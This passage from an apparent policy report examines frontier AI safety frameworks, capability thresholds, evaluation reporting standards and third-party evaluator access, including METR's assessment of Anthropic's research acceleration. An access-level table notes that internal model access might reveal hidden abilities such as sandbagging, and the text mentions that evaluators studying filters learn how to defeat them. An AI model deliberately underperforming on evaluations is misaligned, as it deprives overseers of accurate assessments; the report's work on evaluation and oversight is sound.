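| Anthropic, automated AI research | Anthropic's own models | Replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or help double the pace of AI progress | How to measure the pace |

Anthropic's list has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so a regulator can't ask whether a Claude model has reached Anthropic's equivalent of Critical.

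For its new weapons threshold, Anthropic suggests an unusually specific comparison between what the team could do and what it could do if the best AI models available were those of 2023. A fixed baseline prevents small increases from adding up unnoticed. If each of five releases makes attackers 1.3 times as likely to succeed as the one before, no single release doubles their chances, but together they make success 3.7 times as likely.

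*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 by the risk-management group SaferAI, scored the policies of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without conditions that could be checked. Most scored near zero on looking for unknown risks. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

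The scores measure what companies put in writing, and a company may do more or less in practice. They also depend on SaferAI's standard, which comes from industries with decades of experience and from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, one of the review's authors. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its 34% describes an older version. The finding about risk tolerance still matters for enforcement, because California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, and it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to keep risk "acceptable".

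### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI applied two standards of proof to the same capability threshold. On 6 August 2026, after a few days of results and expert assessments, it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level, which was enough for it to tighten security. It took nearly four more weeks to confirm the capability. This order was sensible because waiting for confirmation would have left the model under weaker controls.

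The evidence for ruling it in consisted mostly of individual successes. OpenAI reported that, in the expert-led assessments, Astra built an attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a web file. It also linked several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. One real success is enough to show that a model can do something, but the definition requires exploits of all severity levels in "many" hardened systems, and one browser and one operating system may not be enough. OpenAI's account also leaves out how much the experts guided the model, although the definition excludes human intervention.

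When OpenAI announced the rating, it also described the threshold more loosely than in the formal definition. It replaced "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step" and dropped the requirement about all severity levels. The looser wording did little harm in this case because it led to more caution, but similar looseness could let a company keep a future model below the threshold. OpenAI hasn't published a score that would have kept Astra below Critical, so outsiders can't tell what evidence would have changed its decision.

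AISI used Zero Energy, a network that had gone through a security design review, to test something close to the definition's other condition, which is an attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. The result supports the rating, but it came three months after OpenAI's decision and so could not have informed it.

OpenAI's decision to release Astra depended on a different standard, its risk tolerance. OpenAI judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". That phrase contains no probability or amount of harm, so even an evaluator who accepts the Critical rating has no stated level to check the release against.

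### Anthropic's forecast

Anthropic can meet its threshold for automated AI research without a test result, in either of two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice both the rate it would expect and the fastest extended rate it has seen without significant help from AI. In the second case, it must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

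Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined gain of 9×. At twice that rate, the gain in a year would be 9², or 81×. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily achieve this, because research also depends on things like computing power.

Anthropic revised this threshold in July 2026 to settle a difficult case. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its normal rate without AI tools, but the tools kept it at the normal rate. AI would then have doubled progress relative to having no AI help, but the overall rate would be unchanged. Under the revised wording, this doesn't meet the threshold, because Anthropic wants to capture the start of a process in which improvements in AI speed up further improvements.

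On 10 November Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traced the wording through successive versions. On 2 November Anthropic had written that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It based the 10 November announcement on expected future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. The day before that announcement, Anthropic stated in the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. This is compatible with the filing, which concerned a trend rather than a single model. On the replacement route, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

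The observed rate was already close to the threshold. In August Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, but according to Zinner, METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version of that report. On the 9× baseline in Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean a gain of about 76× a year, compared with 81× for a factor of 2, and it is doubtful that anyone can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell them apart. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Those models date from a week after the revised wording took effect, so it would be useful to know the result under the old wording too.

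A forecast can give earlier warning than benchmark trends, which show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened. Anthropic admits that it has in the past noticed an acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast as they could check a score. The filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

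Using a forecast to justify precautions is also safer than using one to justify going without them. If Anthropic overestimates acceleration, it tightens security earlier than it needed to. If it had used an equally private forecast to conclude that the threshold was still far away, a mistake could have left a dangerous process without extra controls.

It is unclear what the announcement obliges Anthropic to do. Its policy requires an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, and defines such a model as one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic has announced that it met the threshold as a company, but not that any particular model did. On a narrow reading, it therefore doesn't yet have to get an outside review. The policy also contains plans to log all critical AI development work and search the logs for dangerous behaviour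 by staff or AI systems, but it doesn't require an automatic pause. Anthropic says it is still evaluating the implications.

A regulator could check such a forecast without publishing the sensitive evidence. Anthropic could confidentially tell the regulator what rate it expects by a certain date, how it will measure that rate and what result would show the forecast was wrong. After that date, the regulator could compare the forecast with what happened and decide how much weight to give the next one.

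## What goes in the written report and what is held back

The record of a test is everything the evaluator keeps, including tasks, prompts, code, logs, scores and failed attempts. A report is the part of the record that a particular reader gets. A justification is the reason for a choice, such as why the evaluator used multiple-choice questions, and a report can describe every choice without justifying any of them.

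OpenAI ran the Virology Capabilities Test on its o3 model and an earlier model, o1, and its April 2025 report on o3 gave both scores as 59%. The report stated that the format was multiple choice with one correct answer, but it didn't explain how the format affected the results. A reader would therefore have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at troubleshooting virology experiments.

SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, which requires the model to find every correct answer. This time o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that the easier format may have been saturated. Guessing is also much less likely to succeed in the recommended format. On a hypothetical question with five options, a blind guess is right 20% of the time if one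 answer is correct, but only about 3% of the time if any combination could be.

SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it. But OpenAI could have warned readers about the format, as it did in the same report for ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory protocols that it had changed from multiple choice to open-ended answers.

### The STREAM standard

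Medical researchers report clinical trials using a shared checklist called CONSORT. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a similar checklist for question sets that test chemical and biological abilities, after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | What the report should contain |
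|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The ability tested and its threat model; which results would rule the ability in or out; an example question and response |
| Construction and grading | The number of questions; their type and the scoring method; how the evaluator wrote the marking criteria and checked their quality. For human graders: who they were, how they graded and how often they agreed. For a grading model: which model, how it graded, and whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other models |
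| Elicitation | The exact model version; the safeguards that were on and any changes to elicitation; the techniques, in enough detail |
| Model performance | Representative figures such as the mean or maximum; the uncertainty and number of runs; results under other test conditions |
| Baseline | With a human baseline: who took part and how the evaluator recruited them; their scores and how their test differed from the model's; how the evaluator got them to perform well. Without one: why not, and another point of comparison |
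| Interpretation | A conclusion tied to the evidence; what would prove it wrong, and whether the evaluator registered this in advance; predictions about the near future; how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment; notable disagreements |

The grading details in a report can matter as much as the score. Suppose a grading model accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. A tested model that answers 40% of the questions correctly would then score 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 50%. A reader can correct for this only if the evaluator compared the automatic grades with human ones and reported the result.

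The interpretation items cover information that companies usually keep internal. Before relying on a conclusion, a regulator would want to know if staff had only two days to interpret the results or if the company's own virologists disagreed.

STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, so a company could get full marks for describing a useless test perfectly. The standard also excludes uplift studies and red-teaming. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to other domains, such as cybersecurity.

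### Three model reports from 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who had all helped write STREAM, applied it to the reports on o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published between April and June 2025, before the standard existed. For most tests, two of the three graded the report independently, and all three then settled disagreements, in a few cases by majority vote. Before finalising the grades, they invited the companies to object. A criterion counted as partly met if the report contained a defined minimum of information.

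Results varied even within one report. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partly met in one or more of the three reports, so each company could have improved a good deal by copying the others. No company met the other seven. None published an example question, a full account of elicitation or specific conditions that would prove its conclusion wrong.

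The lack of an example question mattered most for private tests. Anthropic's report covered 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions" that outsiders could not see. Readers couldn't tell whether the questions required the model to recall facts or to plan, and these abilities would help an attacker in very different ways.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other sources, Gemini outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. They disclose that the experts took a harder format of the virology test than Gemini did, which weakens the comparison. A human baseline can therefore mislead readers unless the evaluator explains how the human and model tests differed.

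These scores are now out of date because newer models have replaced all three. They probably also make the industry of the time look better than it was, since Reed and colleagues chose companies that already published a lot. Some competitors had released no report for their main models, or one with too little detail to grade.

### Who ran the test, and on what terms

STREAM covers little about the evaluators. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template for reporting who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. In each area, the evaluator should give its justifications, assumptions and limitations. An audit card should also state when the result expires, for example after substantial fine-tuning or a change in how people use the model.

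Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on how much of this evaluators already disclosed, using a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 0.86. Reports did best on limitations (1.30) and on what the evaluators had tested (1.25), and worse on assumptions (0.56) and access (0.35). Most gave some justification, but usually in general terms rather than for particular choices, the same gap as in OpenAI's virology result.

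The lowest average, 0.15, was for how the developer had selected and paid the evaluators. Seventeen of the 20 reports gave no information about this. Many of these were developers' reports on their own tests, where the question may have seemed irrelevant, but all the reports by METR, Apollo Research and AISI in the sample also scored zero. Reporting also varied within companies. The average scores of Google DeepMind's four documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44.

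As with STREAM, the scores reflect disclosure, not quality. An evaluator who admitted that nobody had reviewed the work, and explained why, would get full marks for review.

### Government guidance

NIST's draft guidance AI 800-2, which was open for comment from January to March 2026, is voluntary and applies to question sets on any subject. Its three parts cover setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. STREAM covers what an evaluator should write about a finished test, while AI 800-2 also gives technical staff guidance on decisions they make before testing starts.

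NIST asked commenters which practices in its draft were established and which were only emerging. A regulator who cites the draft should make the same distinction, because an evaluator may have a good reason to depart from an emerging practice.

In *What information should AI evaluators share?* (2026), Canada's industry department (ISED) set out broader principles. Under these principles, an evaluator should start by stating the purpose of the test and the kind of use it represents. It should also disclose its relationship with the developer and say how far people checked any automatic grading.

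ISED asks for a confidence interval with almost every score. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. By the same method, a model that answers 87 correctly has an interval of about 79% to 92%. The four-point difference is therefore weak evidence that the second model is better on questions of this kind.

These principles cover more kinds of test than STREAM or the NIST draft, but they are harder to enforce. An official can check whether a report contains a confidence interval, but whether it says "enough" about the purpose of the test is a matter of opinion.

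### Tracing a score to its source

Checklists create work for evaluators, who often don't fill them in. In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by building software that collects published information and arranges it in a common format, so evaluators don't have to complete every field.

The software traces each score through up to five levels: the family of tests, any composite index, the particular benchmark, the subset of questions and the scoring rule. For instance, someone might report that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The software traces that score to the advanced questions in a version called MATH-500, scored by accuracy. Another model's MATH score might come from different questions.

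Ghosh and colleagues applied the tool to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and nearly 102,000 results (the paper gives both 101,843 and 101,955). In 96.5% of cases, at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the prompt template or the maximum length of an answer. For results that both a developer and an outside party reported, the outside parties supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers supplied none. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation the tool checks for.

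Scores for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs came from a single party, so readers could rarely check one source against another. When more than one organisation had reported results on the same measure, those results differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Some of these differences may have harmless causes, such as a different prompt or a larger token budget, but readers can't tell without the settings.

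Most of these results come from general benchmarks, so the figures are only indirect evidence about dangerous-capability tests. The tool may also count information as missing when an evaluator published it in a place or format that the tool doesn't read. Even so, the figures are low enough that a regulator shouldn't assume a published score comes with the details needed to reproduce it.

### Agreement and disagreement

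The Evals-Consensus project used the Delphi method to try to find out which practices the field can agree on. In this method, experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again, usually without knowing who said what. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), a monthly newsletter, described the project as a pre-registered protocol with participants from governance, policy, academia, industry and evaluation practice.

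The project released its first guidance in June, after a public consultation, along with a statement signed by individuals and organisations around the world. According to the *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), the guidance recommends shared practices for constructing, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations. Experts' willingness to accept these practices doesn't show that the practices make results more accurate, and a Delphi process can drop a good idea because one group finds it too costly.

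*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for registering an evaluation in advance and then reporting it, which makes the plan the first part of the record. Two of the authors work at the EU AI Office.

Developers and outside researchers disagree most clearly about how much to disclose about elicitation. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to describe the techniques in detail, because otherwise readers can't interpret a low score. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which reflects discussions among the industry body's member AI companies, would usually limit those details to trusted experts. The Forum acknowledges that many experts favour publication but says there was not enough agreement for it. As a compromise, it suggests companies could publish the number of hours they spent on elicitation or the general kind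 of technique, such as giving the model tools.

The number of hours spent on elicitation is a poor measure of whether it succeeded. A company could instead publish how much elicitation raised a score, for example from 30% to 45%, and withhold the prompts it used. This would give an attacker little help.

Opinions also differ on how uniform reports should be. ISED notes that common templates make results easier to compare, but warns that rigid ones could encourage gaming or hinder new methods. For a regulator, a short compulsory core with room for additions would probably be enough. The core could include the model version, safeguards, number of runs and rule for interpreting the score, since these apply to nearly every test.

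### Reasons for withholding information

Hazardous content is the most obvious thing to hold back. A question set on biological weapons may contain correct answers that would help someone make such a weapon. Instead of publishing the full set, the evaluator can describe how it wrote and checked the questions, and include an example with the name of the virus removed.

Successful attack methods are also sensitive, because a full account of a jailbreak or an unpatched software flaw serves as instructions for exploiting it. ISED recommends sending such findings securely to the developer or a government institute and giving the public only a general description.

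Test items also need protection because published answers can leak into training data. Evaluators sometimes add "canary strings", unusual pieces of text that help developers find and remove test data, but these don't reliably keep it out of training. ISED therefore recommends keeping some items private, which also gives evaluators a clean score to compare with the score on public items. Because developers can use public items to generate similar training questions, ISED thinks evaluators have to withhold a large share of a test to reduce the risk substantially.

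Outside experts can't find mistakes in test questions they haven't seen, so a private test needs more checking by someone with access than a public one does.

### Tiers of disclosure

The Frontier Model Forum sorts information about biological tests into three tiers.

| Who gets it | Information |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question and field; general methods; participants' expertise; models tested; example tasks; method of analysis; main findings; limitations; full methods and results for public benchmarks |
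| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Detailed threat models; detailed methods; detailed interpretation of results; elicitation techniques |
| Those responsible for managing the risk, such as the developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific weaknesses in a model; training data; private question sets |

The Forum allows many of these items to change tier depending on the result. For example, if a test finds that a model gives dangerous help and lacks adequate safeguards, naming the model could attract attackers. The Forum suggests that details of a weakness could be shared more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months.

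Some experts want companies to disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The details are less hazardous in that case, and outsiders have more reason to check them because a weak test can easily produce a reassuring result. But if a company publishes full details for every harmless model and then withholds them for one, attackers will learn which model is worth their time. The company could avoid this by deciding before the test what it will publish regardless of the result, and limiting that to information that is safe either way.

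ISED uses separate versions of the report for the public, trusted actors and the developer. This matters for vulnerabilities because a developer may need the exact attack to fix a problem, while a government official may only need to know that the attack works and how serious it is.

### Checking what the public can't see

Under STREAM, a company that leaves a sensitive detail out of its report gives it to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and prints that party's statement in the report. Reed and colleagues counted such a statement as meeting the criterion. The statement's strength as evidence depends on what the third party did. "We reran 20 tasks with these elicitation methods and got scores within two points" is evidence that the methods produced the reported result, whereas "We have seen the elicitation methods" confirms only that they exist.

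A regulator can also compare the report with the record. If the report describes 12 runs but the computer logs show 36, the regulator can ask what happened to the other 24. The regulator can also choose questions at random from the private set, have independent experts answer them, and check the answers against the evaluator's marking guide. The evaluator shouldn't choose the sample, because it might avoid questions it has doubts about.

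An evaluator can also prove that it hasn't changed a private file since the test. It publishes a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file, before the first run. Anyone who later receives the file can recompute the code, and even a small change would produce a different one. The hash tells the public almost nothing about the file's contents. It also doesn't show whether the questions were good, so a regulator still has to read them.

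The EU AI Office can do much of this already, since companies must send it samples with the Model Report and it can ask for more. American states have less to work with. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent auditors do similar work, using secure access to information that companies don't publish.

### A specimen entry

The entry below describes an invented test of an invented model. The regulator would get all four columns, and the public would get only the first three.

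| Choice | What the evaluator did | Why | Regulator only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Assumed a criminal gang that locks small firms' files and demands a ransom | Most such attacks fail to reach the backups, and firms with backups rarely pay | Case files behind this claim |
| Task | Built 100 simulated office networks. The model starts on one infected computer and must take over the backup server | Testing real firms would be illegal. The simulation is easier than reality because nobody monitors it, and harder because there are no careless staff to trick | The 24 networks used for the score |
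| Elicitation | Turned safeguards off and tuned prompts and tools on the other 76 networks. The tuning score rose from 18% to 31%, and the last four changes together added less than one point | The gang could use a jailbreak and copy a public scaffold. Separate networks keep tuning from inflating the score | Prompts, tools and the elicitation log |
| Attempts | Allowed five attempts per network at about $10 each, and counted a network as solved if any attempt worked | The gang attacks many firms, would spend about $50 on each, and knows at once when it has succeeded | Logs of all 120 runs |
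| Threshold | Set the capability threshold at 20% of such networks. Fixed the rule before the first run: 0–1 solved is below, 9 or more is above, and 2–8 is unclear, so precautions apply | The gang now reaches the backups in 10% of attacks, and the company treats a doubling as severe. The cut-offs come from one-sided 95% bounds | Evidence for the 10% figure |
| Result | Found that the model solved 6 of 24 networks, or 25% (95% interval 12% to 45%). The company applied the precautions | Two reviewers read the logs of every success and found no cheating | Working attacks from the successful runs |

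An official should first question the choice of five attempts, because it could change the result. If the gang would spend $200 on each firm, it could make 20 attempts, and the model would need to solve only three more networks to count as above the threshold. The evaluator could test this with 15 more attempts on each of the 18 unsolved networks, for about $2,700.

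## Independence and access

The regulator who wants those 15 extra attempts also has to decide who should make them. An outside team has less of a stake in the results than the company does, but it can help only if the company gives it access to the model and lets it report what it finds.

People discussing third-party evaluation often confuse four properties of an evaluator. Competence is the knowledge and skill to run the test properly. Independence is freedom from the developer's influence over the evaluator's money, management and work. Access is what the developer lets the evaluator see and use. Freedom to publish is the right to report results, including unwelcome ones, without the developer's permission. A company's safety staff have competence and excellent access without independence. A university group that tests the public version of a model is independent and can publish what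 it likes, but it can't turn off the safeguards or see the model before release.

The same evaluator can have different combinations of independence and access at one developer. In September 2026, METR (2026) published a preliminary assessment of how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examined part of the company's August risk report. In November, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

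| METR's work | What METR could use | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and 10 business days of access to the model | Review and edit it before METR signed off |
| Misalignment review (October) | The internal version of the risk report | Redact it or veto publication |
| Research acceleration (November) | Eleven weeks of internal data and about 15 interviews | Redact any non-public information |

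Anthropic used neither of its powers over the October review, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change any of their conclusions during Anthropic's check. But published reviews alone don't show whether a developer has vetoed others. A regulator should therefore ask for a list of every outside evaluation the developer arranged, including unpublished ones.

### The Code's rule on external evaluators

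Appendix 3.5 of the EU Code of Practice requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators must know the risk in question well and have experience evaluating models. They must also have adequate information security and agree to protect confidential information.

The rule exempts a company from using external evaluators if it shows that its model is similarly safe to an earlier one. It also exempts a company that searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint anyone who qualified. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

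The second exemption made sense when few organisations could do this work, but a company could abuse it by setting security demands that no small evaluator can meet, or by starting late. A call lasting 20 business days, followed by the 20 business days that the Code considers appropriate for most evaluations, takes eight weeks. A company that releases models more often than that needs standing agreements with evaluators, and a regulator could reasonably reject the excuse that it ran out of time.

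The AI Office is developing a scoring system to define a "qualified" evaluator, and whether one was available depends on that definition. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop on 15 July 2026, at which the Office presented its proposal to experts from 19 organisations. The proposal scores evaluators on qualification, which covers expertise in the subject and skill in evaluating models, and on independence, which means freedom from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

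The experts mostly welcomed the proposal but raised questions and concerns. They suggested clarifications to the scoring system and commented on the criteria for financial and managerial independence. The Office replied at the workshop and in a written report in October, which it says reflects its current view and is open to change.

Financial independence is hard to score because evaluators can depend on developers for things other than money. METR took no payment for its November assessment, but it used free tokens from Anthropic and could not have done the work without the company's consent. An evaluator that earns 5% of its income from a developer may be less dependent on it than an unpaid evaluator whose reputation relies on continued access.

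If the Office adds the scores together, an evaluator with 9 out of 10 for qualification and 3 for independence will get the same total as one with 6 for both, even though a reassuring result from the first deserves much less trust. A minimum score on each criterion would prevent great skill from making up for a conflict of interest.

If the Office published its scores, it could also check a company's claim to have found no suitable evaluator. The requirements would apply only to evaluators that providers engage. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the July workshop excludes experts whom the Commission itself appoints to test a model under the AI Act.

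### What each level of access can reveal

The Code requires "appropriate" access for external evaluators but doesn't specify what access is appropriate. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels, which they match to the Code's terms "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative". Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator can find |
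|---|---|---|
| AL1 | The model's answers and written reasoning, a version without safety training, the option of turning filters off, basic information about training, and at least 20 business days | Obvious dangers and weaknesses, and whether a failure was a refusal or a real inability |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, the probabilities behind the model's answers, the filters' responses, and details of the company's test methods | Abilities that prompts alone don't bring out, more precise scores, and less obvious gaps in the safeguards |
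| AL3 | The model's internal activity, full internal test reports and transcripts, and more than 20 business days | Hidden abilities or behaviour that tests of outputs miss, possibly including sandbagging, and errors in the company's own results |

The probabilities in AL2 can save a lot of testing. If a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly 30% of the time, an evaluator who sees only its answers needs about 320 tries to estimate that rate to within five percentage points. With the probabilities, the evaluator can read the rate from a single query. This works for short, direct answers, but not for an agent task with thousands of steps.

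Charnock and colleagues think companies could already provide AL2 without much added risk. They based the levels on public information, so companies may have privately given more access than the researchers knew about. As far as the researchers could tell, no outside evaluator had yet tried AL3 on a closed model.

A single level can also misdescribe an evaluation. For its November assessment, METR had far more time and internal information than AL1 provides. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to try Anthropic's unreleased models, so its model access was below AL1. A report should therefore state separately what model access the evaluators had, what information they saw and how long they had.

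### How far to trust the conclusion

The four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* describe how much confidence an audit can justify. An audit examines a company's safety and security practices as well as its models.

At AAL-1, the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge the properties of a particular system. At AAL-2 they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at the whole organisation. They could therefore find, for instance, that the company uses a model internally with weaker controls than it applies to customers. At AAL-3 they take even fewer of the company's claims for granted. At AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception by the company.

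*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two levels aren't feasible yet, so every audit still depends partly on the company being honest with its auditors. A regulator that can punish false answers has some protection against dishonesty, but a nonprofit that works at the company's invitation has very little.

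Staff of METR and Apollo Research are among the proposal's 48 listed authors, and their organisations could gain work from it. However, the proposal would require auditors to disclose financial ties, impose waiting periods on people who move between auditors and AI companies, and create a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

### The developers' case for limits

Developers have good reasons to limit access. An evaluator who can retrain a model and study its filters learns how to defeat them, and attackers would gain that knowledge if it leaked. The probabilities behind a model's answers can help a rival work out the model's size and design. Evaluators who work with several companies may also unintentionally carry ideas between them.

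Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys for public models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to get internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but it counts both incidents as near misses and has since spent more on security.

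Access also takes staff time and can delay a release. A company may change its model so much over 20 business days that the evaluators' results no longer apply to the version it releases.

Charnock and colleagues argue that companies can manage most of these problems with methods from other industries. The model can stay on the developer's servers, evaluators can read sensitive documents on site, and their accounts can expire automatically. A single liaison can save staff time. These measures work well for files and models but less well for ideas, because an evaluator can't forget a training method that would help a competitor. Anthropic gave a similar reason for withholding much of METR's evidence in November.

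### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR investigated how much AI was speeding up the development of Anthropic's models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. METR's list of what Anthropic provided, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), includes training metrics, the computing power used for each kind of training, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations.

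Most of the METR team concluded that, on well-specified tasks (those with a clear goal and a gradable result), Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The public evidence comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmarks. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers uncertainty about each model's score but not METR's choices of method. Different assumptions about how task difficulty varies gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned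 to benchmarks than other developers' models.

METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the current acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have worked at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these estimates little weight. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for it to run.

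News coverage omitted some of these limits. The opening line of AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the restriction to well-specified tasks.

METR could freely publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, saying it could help competitors move faster. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions cover METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration. Readers making a forecast therefore can't judge from the published index whether the faster pace will last.

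METR negotiated the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but warned that readers still had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them as commercially necessary.

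Access also let METR compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR argued that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate but would have left readers more certain than Anthropic was, a problem that testing a model could not have revealed.

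METR's own review of that report still agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low.

### What a regulator could rest on it

A regulator could use the assessment as good evidence that Anthropic's progress had sped up. The main analysis, the internal models and METR's reading of the private evidence all support this, although one set of assumptions gives an acceleration of only 1.1. The assessment is weaker evidence about the cause, because the 80% figure is a judgement and Anthropic's researchers disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

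It can't show whether the acceleration has passed a particular value, such as 2. The confidence interval extends well above and below that value, and the evidence that might narrow it is private. Anthropic's announcement five days later that it had met its threshold doesn't change this, because the company relied on its expectations about future models.

The table of redacted evidence may be the most useful part for a regulator because it shows which documents persuaded an expert team. An official with the power to demand documents could ask for those first. Mowshowitz similarly wants the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full report. The regulator would also need staff who could interpret the material, since even METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure what much of it meant.

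Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views. She thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify, so evaluators should investigate open questions and produce new evidence. If they published it, outside scientists could reach their own conclusions, companies could learn from one another, and everyone could tell good evaluators from bad ones.

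This differs from an audit, which mainly checks a company against its claims and standards. Publishing evidence matters more in Cotra's version because there is no agreed standard for a simple pass or fail. METR's assessment shows how hard it is to get deep access and also publish the evidence. If METR had insisted on publishing everything, Anthropic might have refused it access.

### Embedded evaluation

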